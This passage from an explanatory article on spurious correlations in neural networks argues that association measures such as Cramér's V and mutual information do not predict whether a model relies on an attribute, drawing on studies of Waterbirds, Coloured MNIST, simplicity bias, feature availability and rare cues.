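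Many of the most detectable attributes in these records were missing measurements. For example, the data contain a negative placeholder wherever nobody recorded a temperature, so any model can detect that the measurement is missing. Finding an attribute inside a trained network is not evidence that the network uses it for its predictions, because a network can retain information that doesn't affect them.

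### Detectable attributes that a model should use

An attribute can score highly on both utility and detectability because it is relevant. The shape of the lesion in a skin image might be such an attribute, and a good model should use it. Drenkow and colleagues say that someone who knows the field must decide whether a high-risk attribute is a reasonable feature or a flaw in the data. Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and the lesion's location on the body out of their ranking for HAM10000 because these are clinically relevant to skin cancer.

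It can be difficult to decide whether a model detects an attribute when attributes overlap. In two of the three tasks with medical records, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. Earlier work on the same records also found that models probably did not encode race or sex beyond what the specialty explained. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that relied on the specialty could therefore treat patients differently by sex or race without detecting either separately.

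## Whether the attribute adds to the core features and how easily it is learned

A model can detect an attribute that is strongly associated with the label and still have no use for it. In Waterbirds, for example, the background adds nothing for someone who recognises the bird. I(A;Y) ignores the core features, C. To take them into account, one can calculate a conditional mutual information that holds them fixed:

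I(A;Y|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|A,C)

The conditional mutual information I(A;Y|C) is how much the attribute A lowers the best achievable log loss in predicting the label Y when the core features C are already known. An ideal predictor, one that makes the best possible use of its input on data like the training data, gains from the attribute only if I(A;Y|C) is above zero.

If the core features determine the label, they leave no uncertainty for the attribute to remove, so I(A;Y|C) is zero even if V is 1. Waterbirds comes close to this because the species determines the label, though a small or blurred bird may leave some doubt. Suppose the two labels are equally common, the visible bird indicates the right label in 99% of pictures, the background matches the label in 95%, and the two kinds of error are independent. The background then shares 0.71 bits of mutual information with the label but adds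 only 0.04 bits once the bird is known, and when the two disagree, the label indicated by the bird is still more likely to be correct.

An attribute can also add to the core features even when it is uncorrelated with the label. Suppose two equally large hospitals each have as many sick patients as healthy ones, and one of them stores its X-rays as negatives. Sick patients have a white patch in the first hospital's images and a black patch in the second's, and healthy patients have the opposite. The label is then the *exclusive-or* of the hospital and the colour of the patch, so neither is informative alone but together they determine it. V and I(A;Y) are zero for the hospital, yet I(A;Y|C) is 1 bit, the highest possible value. A model can't do better than chance on these images without using some sign of the hospital.

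So a high association score is neither sufficient nor necessary for an ideal predictor to use an attribute.

### Coloured MNIST

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and Coloured MNIST is a version in which the colour is a better guide to the label than the shape. Yao and colleagues used 30,000 training images, with digits from 0 to 4 in one class and those from 5 to 9 in the other. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape matches the label in only 75% of the images. The colour, red or green, matches it in 80%. If the classes are equally common and the two kinds of mismatch are independent for a given label, the values are:

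| Known to the predictor | Information about the label | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.19 bits | 75% |
| Colour | 0.28 bits | 80% |
| Both | 0.40 bits | 80% |

The colour adds 0.21 bits of information about the label beyond what the shape provides. The two agree in 65% of the images, and when they do, they are right 92% of the time. When they disagree, the colour is right 57% of the time and the shape 43%. The best guess therefore always follows the colour, and the shape affects only how confident a predictor should be.

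In Yao and colleagues' tests, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 0.0% and an average accuracy of 27.8%. They describe the association between colour and label as having the same direction in the test set as in training, but a model that relied on colour would then have had a high average accuracy. The low average makes sense only if the test set reversed the association.

V is 0.60 for Coloured MNIST and 0.87 for Waterbirds, where the same kind of network classified 63.7% of the worst group correctly. The size of the smallest group doesn't explain the difference either. Each mismatched group makes up about 10% of the Coloured MNIST training set, while waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. A likely explanation is that the bird predicts the label better than the background does in Waterbirds, so a model can lower its training loss by learning to recognise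 birds. In Coloured MNIST, a model does best on the training data by following the colour.

The network could learn the shapes. When Yao and colleagues gave all four groups the same number of images, ordinary training reached 73.7%, close to the 75% limit that the flipped labels impose.

The model therefore learned from its training data, even though it fails on the reversed colours. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result, that relying on a spurious feature can improve a regression model's performance on new data from the training distribution.

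### Partial information decomposition

I(A;Y|C) combines two different things, what the attribute reveals by itself that the core features don't, and what it reveals only in combination with them. *Partial information decomposition* separates these. It divides the information that A and C together provide about the label into four parts, none of them negative:

- *unique* information in the attribute
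- unique information in the core features
- *redundant* information, which either one provides
- *synergistic* information, which only the combination provides

The parts are related to the familiar measures as follows:

I(A;Y) = unique in A + redundant

I(C;Y) = unique in C + redundant

I(A;Y|C) = unique in A + synergistic

There are four unknowns and three equations, so one needs a further definition. A common one takes the unique information in A to be the lowest value that I(A;Y|C) could have if the table of A against Y and the table of C against Y both stayed the same. With this definition, the examples so far come out very differently:

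| Bits | Unique in attribute | Unique in core features | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, if every bird is recognisable | 0 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.09 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| X-rays, one hospital storing negatives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The shape has no unique information in Coloured MNIST under this definition, because its table with the label could be reproduced from the colour alone. Changing the colour in a random 8.3% of the images would make it match the label 75% of the time, as the shape does. Other definitions would divide the information differently.

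In *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2025) use the four parts to assess a dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it. They compare several candidate measures of spuriousness, propose a new one, and report that it agrees with worst-group accuracy on six benchmark datasets.

An earlier version of the work used the unique information in the background as the measure. For Waterbirds, the researchers cut each picture into bird and background, trained a network to compress each part, and clustered the compressed versions. They then calculated the decomposition from a table of bird cluster, background cluster and label. They did the same for two versions of Dominoes, a dataset whose images show a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle is the label and the digit is the spurious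 feature.

| | Unique information in background or digit | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.167 | 29.8% |
| Waterbirds, balanced groups | 0.0001 | 86.6% |
| Waterbirds, each background half land and half water | 0.0001 | 93.0% |
| Dominoes 1.0 | 0.173 | 90.7% |
| Dominoes 2.0 | 0.562 | 79.8% |
| Dominoes 2.0, balanced groups | 0.246 | 86.9% |

Within each dataset, worst-group accuracy was higher when unique information was lower. This relationship was much weaker across datasets. Waterbirds and Dominoes 1.0 have almost the same unique information, but their worst-group accuracies differ by 61 points. Cramér's V is similarly limited for comparing datasets.

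The estimates also depend heavily on the clustering. The unique information in the birds was estimated at less than 0.000001, although the bird determines the label and should have about 0.24 bits. The clusters evidently lost most of what distinguishes a waterbird from a landbird. The low value may therefore reflect how hard the birds are to sort without labels more than how much information they contain.

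The researchers acknowledge that a small change in the dataset can greatly affect the values, and that computing them requires first separating the core features from the spurious ones, which is not always straightforward. For example, a mask can separate a bird from its background, but it can't separate a skin lesion from the camera's effect on the photograph.

### Simple features

An ideal predictor would not use the background in Waterbirds if it could recognise every bird, but real networks do. They tend to rely on simple features even when better ones are available.

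Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that classifies the data as well as the feature allows. A *linear* feature needs one threshold, with one label above it and the other below. In a *seven-slab* feature, the labels alternate across seven ranges of values, so a classifier has to learn six thresholds.

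One of Shah and colleagues' datasets has a linear feature that is right 95% of the time and many seven-slab features, each right 100% of the time. Any one seven-slab feature determines the label, so an ideal predictor that used one could ignore the linear feature. But the networks relied on the linear feature completely. They got about 95% of the test examples right, and their accuracy dropped to 50% when the researchers shuffled that feature between examples. When the researchers removed it from the training data, the same networks learned the seven-slab features and got everything right.

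They repeated the experiment with images that combine a handwritten digit and a photograph. A zero always appears with a car and a one always appears with a truck, so digit and vehicle each have a V of 1 with the label. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit. Replacing the vehicles with random ones had no effect on their predictions, although one of them could get 95.4% right from the vehicles alone. No association score could have predicted which half of the image the networks would use, because digit and vehicle have the same contingency table with the label.

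Training several networks and combining their predictions didn't remove the preference. Nor did *adversarial training*, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, on a dataset with one linear feature and one three-slab feature.

These datasets are artificial, and real features rarely have boundaries that can be counted. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work relied on partly synthetic data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. More recent evidence suggests that the preference also occurs outside such datasets. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), networks trained on images in which texture is important learned from a few low-frequency patterns, which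 vary gradually across an image, instead of many high-frequency ones, although the high-frequency patterns were more predictive. The proposed explanation is that once a network starts to learn the low-frequency patterns, little error remains to drive the learning of the others.

In their survey of spurious correlations, *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) report that models often learn spurious features early in training and retain traces of them even after learning better ones.

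Networks do not always ignore complex features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same images of digits and vehicles. It selects the highest-ranked components of the networks as their most important features and obtains networks that respond to the vehicles, which shows that the preference for digits is not fixed.

How much a network relies on an attribute also depends on the *optimiser*, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights during training. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, a basic optimiser, with a newer one called Muon on images of handwritten digits that also contain a spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent gave better results because it tends to learn the dominant feature, which was the digit. When the pixel was bright enough to be the dominant feature, Muon did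 better because it learned both features at once. Making the pixel brighter doesn't change how often it appears with each label, so Cramér's V stays the same.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. V and mutual information measure predictivity. Simplicity, size and contrast can each make a feature more available.

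To vary predictivity and availability separately, the researchers generated data with a core feature that predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and a less predictive shortcut. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its values by a constant, which leaves its predictivity unchanged. They measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the statistically optimal classifier did. This comparison matters because the optimal classifier also makes some use of a correlated shortcut.

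When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut, while linear models had little bias.

The researchers also derived a formula for the trade-off. Let μ be the average size of a feature in standard deviations, which is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. Let a be its availability, the constant that multiplies its values. A network is then more sensitive to the feature with the larger product

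a × μ

The network therefore relies more on the 85% feature than on the 90% one if the 85% feature is more than 1.24 times as available. A feature that is right only 60% of the time would have to be about five times as available as the 90% one. The derivation assumes a very wide network with one hidden layer and uses several approximations, so these ratios are not thresholds for real datasets.

In images, a feature can be more available because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when it was less predictive than the smaller shape's. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks use them so readily.

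They also tested images from Waterbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 99% and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy rose on images where bird and background matched and fell on those where they didn't. An optimal classifier would have been much less affected. Making the birds larger, removing patches of the background or removing its colour all improved accuracy on the mismatched images. As in Bell and colleagues' noise tests, these edits changed the harm without changing how often each type of background appeared with each label.

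*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines association and availability in one condition. It considers a linear model with a core feature of strength β_c that always matches the label and a spurious feature of strength β_s that matches it in a share α of the examples. The spurious feature dominates if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

When the labels are equally common and α is the same for both labels, 2α − 1 is Cramér's V. To see where the condition comes from, suppose both weights start at zero. Gradient descent initially changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label, which is β_c for the core feature and β_s × V for the spurious one.

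To dominate, the spurious feature needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature when V is 0.9, but 3.3 times as strong when V is 0.3. A low V therefore offers some protection in this model, but a strong enough spurious feature can still dominate. The two strengths are much harder to estimate in real images, because a network can amplify some features and suppress others as it transforms its input.

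### Model size and the amount of data

A larger model can rely more on a spurious attribute than a smaller one trained on the same data. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied *overparameterised* models, which are larger than needed to fit every training example. They gave small groups extra weight during training. In CelebA, worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for networks large enough to fit every training example. In Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for smaller models and 42.4% for overparameterised ones. Average error improved with size in both datasets.

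Without the extra weight, worst-group error was high at every model size, so the study is not evidence that a small model makes ordinary training safe.

The researchers looked for the cause in simulated data with equally common labels. They varied the share of examples in which attribute and label match, which changes V. They also varied the amount of noise in the spurious features, which has no effect on V. Larger models did worse on the worst group only when the share was high and the spurious features were clear enough relative to the core features. When the share was one half, which makes V zero, larger models did better.

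Their explanation is that an overparameterised model tends towards solutions that require memorising few examples. This can favour the spurious features, as a rough count for their standard settings shows. The attribute matches the label in 90% of the 3,000 examples, so a model that uses the spurious features must memorise the 300 exceptions. The core features are so noisy that even the best rule based on them would get about 16% of the examples wrong, leaving about 480 to memorise.

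The amount of training data can matter too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule is

bits to describe the rule + n × average bits per label given the rule

A complicated rule takes more bits to describe than a simple one, so it shortens the total description only if it saves more than those extra bits when encoding the labels of n examples. Suppose the shape of a digit always indicates its label, but a rule based on shape takes 5,000 more bits (an invented figure) to describe than one based on colour. If the colour matches the label in 80% of the images, it leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty per label, and the shape rule gives the shorter total description after about 6,900 images. If the colour matches in 95%, it leaves only 0.29 bits,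 and the shape rule needs about 17,500 images. A stronger association between colour and label therefore delays the switch to the shape rule, but you can't tell from V alone whether a dataset is large enough for the switch, because V doesn't depend on n.

More data can also make a model less reliable. If every hospital adds its own set of watermarks to its images, memorising them may become worthwhile only after a model has seen many examples. Marty and colleagues tested both cases on a version of Coloured MNIST that also contained watermarks, and report that networks switched between features in the same order as the ideal compressor. With Coloured MNIST as Yao and colleagues built it, more images are unlikely to help, because the colour is both simpler and more predictive than the shape.

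### Rare cues

Networks can also learn a cue that is far too rare to produce a noticeable association. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images from one class and trained networks as usual. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a threshold (0.1 for datasets with ten classes).

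The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing pictures, each with at least 50,000 training images. With the clearest pattern of random noise, three marked images were enough to raise the count substantially in all six combinations of dataset and class. In some cases a single marked image had a measurable effect.

If a pattern appears in only three of MNIST's 60,000 images, all of them zeros, V is about 0.02. If it appears in only one image, V is about 0.01, whichever digit the image shows, so we can't use V to tell this cue from an accident. The pattern's pointwise mutual information with the digit zero is as high as possible, but the same is true of any harmless detail that happens to occur only in a few zeros.

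Availability matters for rare cues too. Patterns spread over the whole image generally had more effect than small ones in a corner. Accuracy fell considerably when every test image had the pattern but hardly changed on ordinary test images, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri describe a natural example from earlier work, in which a training set contained a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then gave any picture with a pink background a higher probability of being "Tony Blair". This is a risk to privacy as well as accuracy, because someone could use it to find out that such a picture was in the training data.

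Most of the evidence comes from patterns that the researchers added themselves. A rise of 0.1 in a probability often won't change the prediction, and adding random noise to the training images or penalising large weights reduced the effect. Still, these experiments show that a Cramér's V near zero doesn't prove that a model will ignore an attribute.

### Eisenstein's objection

If even weak associations can be harmful, it may make sense to remove them all. Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious in a task that requires understanding language, because the rest of the sentence can always change what the word implies. In *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), Eisenstein objects that this treats very different associations alike.

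In Eisenstein's example, both "pizza" and "amazing" are associated with positive opinions in a set of restaurant reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the opinion positive, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Reviewers elsewhere may dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine them using "amazing" as a criticism. The association with "pizza" is therefore much more likely to fail on new data, even if both words have the same Cramér's V with the label.

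Removing every association would also require an implausible balance. Suppose each review has a positive or negative adjective and may contain a negation, as in "the pizza was not greasy". If 10% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones contain a negation, the V between negation and opinion is zero. The adjective, however, matches the opinion in 90% of the reviews and has a V of 0.8. Nobody would want a sentiment classifier to ignore the adjectives. Both values would be zero only if half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contained a negation. Longer and more varied sentences would add more such conditions.

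Even with that balance, the words would still be relevant. Neither the adjective nor the negation would be informative alone, but together they would determine the opinion, just as patch and hospital together determine the label in the X-ray example. In the version with 10% negations, the negation already has zero mutual information with the opinion, but it adds 0.47 bits once the adjective is known.

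Eisenstein recommends focusing on features that are associated with the label but could change without changing it. For example, replacing the actors' names in a film review should not change the review's opinion, even though famous actors may appear more often in positive reviews. Identifying such features requires knowledge of the task, and Eisenstein argues that any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires it too.

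Conditional mutual information and partial information decomposition also require someone to know which features are core. In Coloured MNIST, one could treat colour as the core feature and shape as the attribute. The calculation would then show that shape adds 0.12 bits to colour, with no indication that the roles were reversed.
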